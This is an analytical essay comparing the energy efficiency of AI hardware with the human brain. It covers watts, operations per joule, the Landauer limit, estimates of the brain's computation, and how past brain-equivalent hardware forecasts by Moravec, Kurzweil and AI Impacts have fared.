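# Forecasting whether AI systems will become more efficient than brains

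## What it means to compare the efficiency of a computer and a brain

In computing, energy efficiency is the amount of useful work a machine does per unit of energy. Engineers have raised it for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write, translate and program, which until recently only people could do. People have long asked when, if ever, computers will do as much thinking per unit of energy as the human brain, and these advances make the question more concrete. Some forecasters expect AI systems to become more efficient than the brain within years or decades, while others expect progress to stall before then. A few think AI systems are already more efficient at some kinds of work.

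People care about this comparison partly because they worry about electricity use. *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration and several US state governors signed a pact calling on technology companies to pay for new power plants on PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States that supplies many data centres. Parity, the point at which an artificial system equals the brain on some stated measure of efficiency, would not settle that worry, because total consumption is the energy per task times the number of tasks, and the number of tasks tends to rise as they get cheaper. People also care because energy is part of the price of AI labour, and because the brain may be far less efficient than physics allows, in which case machines could keep improving long after reaching parity.

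### Twenty watts

Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A 20-watt device that runs for an hour uses 72,000 joules, or 0.02 kilowatt-hours. Twenty watts is the usual figure for the human brain. *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) gives it along with two other figures that writers often repeat: the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and 20% of its metabolic load. Some sources use lower numbers. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives about 17 watts, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) gives 12, and the physicist Lawrence Krauss used 10 in *What, Me Worry?* (2015). This factor-of-two range is small compared with the other uncertainties in these comparisons.

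The brain draws this power almost regardless of what its owner is doing. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed imaging studies that track the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, and concluded that effortful, goal-directed tasks raise consumption by only about 5% over rest. Most of the energy goes to maintaining cells and to neural activity unrelated to the task, such as consolidating memories. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, a 2025 account of the review, twenty days of sustained focus use about one extra day's worth of energy. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, also note that the brain's consumption is steady across very different activities. An idle processor, by contrast, draws much less than a busy one. The brain's steady draw makes it hard to say how much power a single thought uses,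 since one could count the full 20 watts or only the extra watt.

At an assumed electricity price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the 20 watts a brain uses would cost a fifth of a cent per hour. An AI system that needed a thousand times as much energy to do the same hour's work would use $2 of electricity, which is less than most hourly wages in rich countries. AI labour could therefore be cheap without matching the brain's energy efficiency. If AI systems came close to matching it, electricity would add very little to the price of their work compared with the cost of the chips.

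People often compare the watts that computers and brains use, but this reveals little about efficiency unless the watts are divided by output. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* compares the brain's 20 watts with the world's largest supercomputer, which draws over a million times more. Jamadar and colleagues compare a 17-watt brain with a 2-megawatt computing cluster and describe the gap as up to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though the ratio of those figures is nearer five. Neither comparison accounts for how much work the computer does. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, raises this objection to comparing the brain with an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that draws hundreds of watts.

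The simplest way to compare the efficiency of a computer and a brain is to count operations per joule, or equivalently, operations per second per watt. For computers, the usual operation is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. According to figures in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, the supercomputer Frontier performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on 21 million watts, or about 80 billion FLOP per joule.

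### Three measures that people confuse

The narrowest measure of efficiency is operations per joule, or its inverse, energy per elementary operation. On a chip, the operation might be one multiplication. In a brain, it is usually a synaptic operation, the effect of one nerve impulse arriving at one synapse (a junction between two nerve cells). Researchers often count a synaptic operation as one multiply-and-add, but this is a convention. A synapse releases chemicals somewhat at random, and its response changes with recent use, so it does more than a multiplier circuit in some ways and less in others.

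Energy per completed task is the energy used to translate a page or answer a question, whatever the mechanism. Efficiency can also be measured by the energy or data needed to acquire the ability.

A system can be far ahead on one of these measures and far behind on another. Anders Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand elements, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. A brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. Even if an 80-watt computer took a whole millisecond to sort the list, it would use 0.08 joules, or about a millionth as much. Yet Sandberg estimates that the average computer operation of the time used about 25 billionths of a joule, while a signal crossing a synapse used about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, so the computer used around two million times as much energy per operation. Both results can be true because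 the computer stores the list compactly and needs few operations, while a person makes each comparison using an enormous network of cells that evolved for other things.

Olin-Ammentorp finds a similar split with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, so his paper can be cited both for and against the claim that AI has overtaken the brain. People speak about 200 words a minute, which is 6 joules per word at 20 watts, and he calculates that twelve language models running on recent Nvidia chips used less than that. But of 170 accelerators (chips built for neural-network arithmetic), most performed fewer operations per joule than even his lower estimate for the brain, 3.5 trillion synaptic operations. The brain also leads in learning. He estimates that training a fairly small language model, with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned),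 takes about as much energy as 25 years of human life.

The per-word result is probably the weakest of these. Olin-Ammentorp concedes that it assumes effective thought requires language. It also counts every word as the same amount of work, though a word from a small model and a word from an expert may represent very different amounts.

### What goes on the bill

All of these numbers depend on the system boundary, meaning which energy use the comparison counts. For the machine, it might count the chip alone, the server with its memory and fans, or the entire data centre with its cooling. For the person, it might count the brain alone, the whole body, or also the energy used during their upbringing.

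The estimate of 6 joules per word counts the brain's full 20 watts. Counting the speaker's whole body, at about 100 watts, raises it to 30 joules, while counting only the extra 5% that the brain uses for effortful thought, about 1 watt, lowers it to 0.3. Estimates for the same person saying the same sentence can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred, and no measurement will settle which is right. Olin-Ammentorp defends using the full 20 watts because the brain cannot opt out of its other work, like seeing and keeping the body stable. For learning, he uses the whole body's 100 watts because the body helps to gather the signals a person learns from. Each choice is reasonable, but a reader who combined the two results would be mixing brain-only and whole-body figures.

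An AI model's energy use also includes training, which means repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs fit a large body of data. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a query. Training happens once, so its energy can be spread over all the queries that follow. A training run of one gigawatt-hour, or 3.6 trillion joules, adds 3,600 joules to each of a billion queries, but only 3.6 joules to each of a trillion. A model's energy per query therefore depends partly on how many queries it ends up answering. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) points out that the brain, by contrast, never stops learning, and that its energy consumption cannot be divided into a part for learning and a part for use.

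In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that critics compare the energy to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question, according to The Indian Express. He said that training a person also takes about 20 years of life and food, as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. In his view, the fair comparison is between a trained model answering a question and a human answering it, and on that basis "probably, AI has already caught up". He is right that if training counts for one side, it should count for the other. His appeal to evolution is weaker, because language models learn from text that those same humans and their descendants wrote, so the energy our ancestors used should count for both sides or for neither. Altman did grant that AI's total energy use, as opposed to its use per query, is a fair concern.

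### The Landauer limit

Physics puts a floor under the cost of one particular act, erasing information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a single bit must release heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Before the erasure the bit might have been a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it is a 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states have become one, so the entropy of the memory has dropped by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, and at temperature T this means taking up kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the result is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, state it the other way up, as about 3.5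 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

This limit applies to each bit erased, not to each operation. One multiplication can erase many bits, and its minimum energy is then many times kT ln 2. In principle, reversible computing would avoid the limit altogether by computing without erasing information.

The system boundary matters here too. Takahashi and Hayashi imagine a machine that receives a memory register already set to all zeros, without counting the energy used to prepare it. The machine can copy information into the register by a reversible operation that gives off arbitrarily little heat, so learning appears to have no minimum energy requirement. But blank memory is itself a resource, which something outside the boundary had to prepare. Once the accounting includes that preparation and the machine has to reuse its memory, the energy requirement of kT ln 2 per bit returns.

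How much improvement remains after parity depends on how far above this floor the brain operates, and published estimates differ widely. Sandberg, using a simple model of nerve cells, estimates a gap of about 11 orders of magnitude. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, a 2026 modelling paper, puts it at a factor of 1.26, counting only the roughly 3 watts that it attributes to computing and communication. If Sandberg's figure is nearer the truth, a machine that matched the brain could still become many orders of magnitude more efficient. On the other figure, a machine that erased as much information as the model brain would have almost no room to improve, though one that did the same tasks with fewer erasures could use less energy.

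### From a gap to a date

The calculation behind most forecasts of parity is short. Suppose the brain is now ahead by some factor, the gap, and machines multiply their efficiency by a fixed factor each year. The brain stays put. Parity arrives when the yearly factors, multiplied together, equal the gap, and taking logarithms gives

years to parity = ln(gap) / ln(yearly improvement factor)

If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, close to the recent trend for AI chips, a tenfold gap closes in about 7 years (2.30 / 0.336). A thousandfold gap takes three times as long, about 21 years, because 1,000 is three factors of ten. The table gives the wait in years for three rates of improvement.

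| Yearly improvement | Gap of 10 | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 1 million | Gap of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times (doubling every 3 years) | 10 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 1.4 times (doubling every 2.1 years) | 7 | 21 | 41 | 82 |
| 1.56 times (doubling every 1.57 years) | 5 | 16 | 31 | 63 |

The 120 in the top row comes from a forecast Krauss made in 2015. He wrote that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about 10¹² times the brain's 10 watts. He assumed that efficiency would double every three years, so closing the gap would take 40 doublings, or about 120 years.

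The arithmetic is correct, but Sandberg disputed both inputs. He replied that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which alone shortens the wait to 63 years. He also objected that 10 terawatts implied a brain performing about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than most published estimates; the median of one collection was 10¹⁸. With that median and the efficiency of a good graphics processor of the time (which Sandberg puts at 0.04 billionths of a joule per FLOP), the gap shrinks to a factor of 4 million and the wait to about 34 years. Sandberg says that assuming an operation count for the brain and then working out its energy use "will give you any answer you want".

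I think that is a little too harsh, because one could say the same of any formula with uncertain inputs, and the two kinds of error behave differently.

The wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, so a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's efficiency moves the crossing date by only 7 years if computers improve by a factor of 1.4 a year. An error in the rate of improvement scales the whole wait. For a gap of 1,000, the wait is 26 years at a factor of 1.3 a year and 17 years at 1.5. The formula also assumes that the rate holds until the crossing, which people who expect a stall deny.

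### What a forecast has to specify

To be checkable, a forecast has to name the measure, the system boundary, the level of performance the machine must reach, and a date, and say how uncertain the date is. Krauss gave a date and a rough measure, but no range of error and no test for whether a machine has the capability of a human mind. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* concludes that, because of the energy required, an AI far beyond human ability is "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future". This sets no date, so there is no year in which it would plainly have failed. The paper also warns that rating a nervous system in FLOP per second may be a mismeasurement, which is as much a problem for its own comparison as for others.

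According to Takahashi and Hayashi's checklist, such a comparison should specify the boundary and the energy accounting, the precision and noise of the measurement, the time span and whether the system resets between trials, the baseline for costs, and the method of estimation. They wrote the checklist for present-day measurements, so a forecaster would also have to specify a date and a probability.

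A forecast could meet all these conditions by giving an 80% probability that, by the end of 2030, a computer on public sale will converse with one user at a time, at a stated score on a stated test, using less than 6 joules per word measured at the wall socket, excluding the energy of training. The restriction to one user matters a lot because the low energy per word that Olin-Ammentorp reports depends on batching, in which a chip serves many requests at once and spreads the energy of reading the model's parameters from memory across them.

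## How much computation a brain does per joule

The brain uses 20 watts, a figure based on measurements of its metabolism. Estimates of its operations per second depend on a chain of assumptions, so published figures for its operations per joule differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives one of the most detailed estimates. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do the tasks people do. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is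 needed at under 10%.

Carlsmith estimates how much computation is enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares his project to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks will do, though a better design might need fewer.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling. A cell affects what a person does only through the signals it sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 nerve impulses per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. A simple model of one impulse's effect takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith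 allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated, so the synapses take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Working out when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which adds another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range.

The main weakness is that nobody knows how much detail the model can leave out. Neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs during live behaviour, so they cannot test whether a simple model of a neuron is good enough. Beniaguev and colleagues built a deep neural network that imitates a single neuron, and Carlsmith notes that a whole brain modelled this way could need about 10²¹ FLOP per second, or 10¹⁰ per neuron. He still finds the case for figures below his range stronger than the case for figures above it. Neurons are noisy and redundant,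 so modelling each one may be unnecessary, and evolution worked within tight limits on volume and energy and could not redesign the brain from scratch.

The functional method estimates how much computation a computer needs to do roughly the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2, a small image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to keep up. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that this work occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, and that a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation. He calls his values for the share of the cortex and the factor of 100 "very made-up". Multiplying 10¹⁰ by 100 and dividing by the shares of the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP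 per second for the brain. Other assumptions widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷.

Estimates based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, span an even wider range. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second would reproduce the retina's detection of edges and motion. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain. But the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to different lighting, among other things. Neural networks that predict its output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith gives this little weight, because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires and because the retina is more specialised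 and less adaptable than the rest of the brain.

The limit method uses physics to cap the FLOP per second needed to match the brain. At the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. A computer that erased one bit per FLOP could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second on that power. The cap falls to about 10²¹ for 8-bit FLOP and to about 10¹⁹ for multiplier circuits of current design. These caps assume a computer that erases bits as it runs. If the brain computes with very few erasures, which physics seems to allow, a conventional computer might need more FLOP per second than the cap to match it. Several of the experts were confident that the brain is far less efficient than this. Carlsmith also thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the cap, partly in deference to them, but he does not consider the argument conclusive.

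The communication method uses the amount of information the brain moves around to estimate how much computation it could make use of. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain's internal communication is no greater than that of a V100, an AI chip that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. By this argument, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second or less would be enough to do what the brain does.

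*Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, estimates the brain's computation using a unit from a supercomputer benchmark. In the benchmark, a machine searches a huge random network of points and links, and its score is the number of links it follows each second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts treated neurons as the points and synapses as the links, then multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 impulses per second to get 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Dividing by the brain's power use of 20 watts gives roughly 1 to 32 trillion traversed edges per joule. The supercomputer Sequoia, the top scorer in November 2014, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range.

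AI Impacts argues that communication is much easier to estimate than computation, because nerve impulses carry most of the brain's long-distance messages and the information in an impulse is fairly easy to quantify. The estimate leaves out signalling inside neurons and treats one impulse as equal to one traversed edge. It also compares the brain, where each neuron has several thousand links, with a benchmark network where each point has about 32. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, since the time a search takes depends mostly on the total number of links.

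Turning TEPS into FLOP is harder to justify. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers could perform 500 to 600 FLOP for every edge they traversed. At that ratio the brain would need 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, at least a hundred times Christiano's figure. But the ratio reflects how engineers build supercomputers, and it overstates what the brain needs if supercomputers have more arithmetic than they can use. AI Impacts quotes John Gustafson of Intel, who complained that vendors had made double-precision arithmetic so fast that its speed hardly predicted performance on the full range of applications any more. Carlsmith did not vet either communication estimate and gives them little role in his conclusion.

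Carlsmith used his judgement, rather than a formula, to get from these ranges to 10¹⁵. He warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower requirements. His figure also covers only arithmetic. A computer that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could not match a brain if it had too little memory, or if its memory were too slow to keep its processors supplied with data.

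### Dividing by the brain's power

Olin-Ammentorp, whose comparison of AI chips with the brain came up earlier, counts only impulses arriving at synapses. He takes a mean firing rate of 0.7 impulses per second, and his lower estimate is

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.7 impulses per second = 7 × 10¹³ synaptic operations per second

7 × 10¹³ operations per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 × 10¹² synaptic operations per joule

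With 10¹⁵ synapses, the result is ten times as high, 3.5 × 10¹³. His whole range comes from uncertainty in the number of synapses, since he holds the other two inputs fixed.

Carlsmith did not express his result per joule, but dividing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Sachin Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, asks how much machine cognition a civilisation's energy supply could support. For comparison, he puts the brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, with a central value of 10¹⁶. Bor-Sung Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, assumes 10¹⁸ operations per second, and he derives a power of 25 watts from a daily energy use of 516 kilocalories.

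For comparison, Sharma takes 10¹² FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for AI hardware in 2026. This is well below the chip makers' peak figures, because it allows for memory access, cooling and idle time. The last column of the table shows how much more efficient than this hardware the brain would be under each estimate.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Watts | Operations per joule | Brain's lead over 10¹² FLOP per joule |
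|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp, low | 7 × 10¹³ | 20 | 3.5 × 10¹² | 3.5 |
| Olin-Ammentorp, high | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 20 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 35 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 20 | 5 × 10¹³ | 50 |
| Sharma, central | 10¹⁶ | 20 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 500 |
| Sharma, high | 10¹⁷ | 20 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5,000 |
| Liang | 10¹⁸ | 25 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 40,000 |

If machines become 1.4 times as efficient each year, they will match the brain's efficiency in about 4 years based on the top row and in more than 31 years based on the bottom row.

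Liang's figure deserves the least trust, because he does not derive it. He cites a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and Advait Madhavan's blog post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*. Madhavan also gives 10¹⁸ without a derivation. When a reader asked in the comments how anyone had measured this, he pointed to an appendix of the same roadmap, said that the estimates there lie between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸, and described the calculations as "back of the envelope". Liang's two references therefore rely on the same list of estimates, and he uses the top of the range Madhavan reported. The bottom of that range would give 4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, close to Carlsmith's figure. Sharma also draws on the roadmap, so where these estimates agree, the agreement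 is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Why the estimates differ

Differences in assumed power explain almost none of the spread, since 20 and 25 watts differ by only a quarter, but differences in assumed firing rate explain much more. Carlsmith notes that many earlier estimates assumed higher rates than his 0.1 to 1 impulses per second. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2022 survey, reports that Ray Kurzweil estimated 10¹⁶ synaptic transactions per second for the brain in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that is 10 to 100 impulses per second at each. The lower rates seem better founded. Olin-Ammentorp cites measurements with a mean of 0.7 per second, and points out that impulses use a lot of energy and that neurons have several mechanisms for keeping them rare. However, some neurons fire far more often than others, and if those neurons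 also have more synapses than average, multiplying the average firing rate by the average number of synapses gives too low a total, as AI Impacts acknowledges.

The estimates also count different things as an operation. If a synaptic operation is one multiply-and-add, it is two FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per impulse, and the supercomputer ratio that AI Impacts used implies 500 to 600. Precision also matters, because multiplying long numbers takes much more energy than multiplying short ones. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that a synapse's strength carries about 4.7 bits of information, so a 4-bit multiplication is probably the nearest equivalent. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) instead rates the brain in double-precision (64-bit) FLOP.

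The effects of these choices multiply, so a tenfold difference in the number of synapses, a fourteenfold difference in firing rate (10 per second against 0.7) and a hundredfold difference in FLOP per impulse together make a factor of 14,000, enough to cover the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

Researchers also disagree about which parts of the brain compute. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, combine incoming impulses in complicated ways before the neuron fires, though researchers once thought of them as passive wires. Other cells and slow-acting chemicals also change how neurons respond. Sharma writes that counting only impulses at synapses gives the low end of his range, and that adding dendrites and then the slower processes raises the estimate by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith accepts that these processes may matter to what the brain does, but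 doubts that they add much computation. Most are slower than nerve impulses, less precise in where they act, or less common. A chemical that drifts through a region over several seconds affects many synapses at once, and a model can represent it with a few numbers that it seldom updates.

This argument works well for slow chemistry but less well for dendrites, which operate as fast as the impulses themselves and throughout the brain. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) shows how much computation dendrites could add. With 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 impulses per second, counting synaptic events gives 10,000 FLOP per second per neuron, or 10⁹ for a fruit fly's whole brain. A detailed electrical model of a neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second, 120 times as much. Carlsmith's upper allowance of a million per neuron covers models that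 need roughly this much computation, though he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

Some of the largest figures are for emulating a brain, which means reproducing its internal activity as well as its abilities. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic transaction for emulation, which makes 10¹⁹ per second, but thought 10¹⁶ enough to match the function of every brain region. Estimates for emulation depend on how much biological detail the model includes. They range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP per second in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). The upper figures have little bearing on AI systems, which do not need to copy a brain's neurons.

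### What newer work adds

Several writers in 2025 and 2026 took Carlsmith's figure or an older one and widened the range around it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from his 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It raises this to 10²⁴ FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ per second, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and allows two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* uses a new model of how the brain stores and processes information, but its figures include a range of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and a separate value of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ for the entire brain. At 20 watts, even the lowest of these figures implies more than a hundred times as much computation per joule as Olin-Ammentorp's upper estimate.

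A better count of synapses would narrow the range most directly, because it would remove up to a factor of ten without our having to settle what computation is. Such counts are hard to obtain, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found no reliable one even for the larval zebrafish, a tiny, intensively studied animal. Recordings of what individual neurons do with their inputs in a behaving animal would help with the larger uncertainty, the number of FLOP per impulse.

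### Whether the brain has a rate at all

The brain may have no single rate of computation to find, in which case more data would not help. Sharma writes that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer", and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives the main reasons for doubt. Brains do not perform floating-point arithmetic. A neuron's behavior can depend on the exact timing of signals and on the chemicals around it, and whether it fires is partly a matter of chance. These events are hard to translate into a computer's operations, and it would probably be a mistake to treat the brain as a somewhat defective computer. The paper still uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ because it needs a benchmark for estimating how many digital minds the world's computers could run.

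Carlsmith largely agrees that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is poorly defined. He compares looking for it to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to, which makes little sense even though one can build a bridge from bricks. He sorts the phrase's possible meanings into four groups and finds problems with each. But he argues that his estimate doesn't need such an equivalence, because some number of FLOP per second would let a computer perform the same tasks as well as the brain does, whatever the brain itself is doing.

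The reply succeeds, and the objection doesn't undermine some of the other figures either. Impulses arriving at synapses are physical events, and a definite number of them occur in the brain each second whether or not they count as computation. Olin-Ammentorp's synaptic operations per joule is therefore a real quantity, though an uncertain one. The objection does apply when someone equates an impulse with a multiplication, which Olin-Ammentorp calls "undoubtedly reductive".

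But Carlsmith's reply changes what the quotient means. If 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is an amount that would probably be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks, then 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule is the efficiency the computer would need to run on 20 watts, not the efficiency of the brain. The efficiency needed also depends on software, because the true minimum may be lower than 10¹⁵. At Sharma's 10¹² FLOP per joule, a machine running a program that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would draw 1,000 watts. If better software could do the same tasks with 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, the same machine would match the brain's 20 watts without any improvement in its chips.

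## Past forecasts of brain-equivalent hardware and how they turned out

Since the 1970s, forecasters have predicted when hardware will match the brain, and some of the predicted dates have arrived. Most of these forecasts concern the price of a computer, not the energy it uses. One of the best known is from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, in which Moravec (1998) expected home computers costing about $1,000 to match the brain's processing power before 2030.

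### A brain for $1,000

Moravec started from the retina because he could compare its work with that of robot vision programs. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

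100 instructions × 1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support for his estimate. The check is weak because he had no independent evidence for that fraction. If Deep Blue had been ten times slower, a three-hundredth might have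 sounded just as plausible.

Moravec's estimates also changed, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹² per second. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* concludes that engineers could close the gap between computers and brains in ten years. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, got 10¹³, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons tend to be larger in the brain than in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. Between the last two estimates, the operations required per dollar rose a hundredfold, but the predicted date hardly changed because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had expected.

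Moravec's 1998 forecast allowed for a slowdown in progress. By his account, $1,000 bought a million instructions per second in 1990. Reaching 10¹⁴ for the same price by 2030 would take about 27 doublings in 40 years, or one every 18 months. He believed that performance was doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s.

### Kurzweil and AI Impacts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was bolder, writing in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about once a year and that the growth rate would itself keep rising. According to a timeline of his predictions in the German computing magazine Computerwoche, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his usual figure for the brain, in 2020. In an earlier interview, Edge's *The Singularity*, he gave twice that figure for the brain and expected computers to reach it in about twenty years.

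According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of the book's argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶, his estimate for all living human brains combined, by the mid-2040s. That increase requires 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. His date of 2045 for the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, therefore depends on much faster growth than he had observed.

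AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses a looser price limit than $1,000 for a computer. It estimates when a machine will do as many computations as a brain for what a person costs to employ, very roughly $100 an hour. Hardware lasts about three years, or 26,000 hours, so the machine could cost $2.6 million. AI Impacts estimates that the brain performs 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so the hardware would have to deliver 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered 0.03 to 3 × 10¹⁰. With the extremes of these inputs, the same formula that converts an energy gap into a date gave an arrival anywhere from 14 years earlier to 41 years later. AI Impacts put a 30% chance on such hardware already existing, 45% on it arriving between then and 2040, and 25% on it arriving later.

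### Checking the prices

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how much computing power a dollar spent on AI chips buys. To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. By the end of 2025 the average dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² of these bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The last column of the table shows this figure divided by what each forecast required.

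| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Price | Required per dollar | Date | Hardware at end of 2025 ÷ requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 | 10⁹ | 2020 or 2030 | 90 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 10¹¹ | before 2030 | 0.9 |
| Kurzweil, from Computerwoche | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 10¹³ | 2020 | 0.009 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 1–34 × 10¹⁶ | $2.6 million | 0.4–13 × 10¹⁰ | 75% by 2040 | 0.7–22 |

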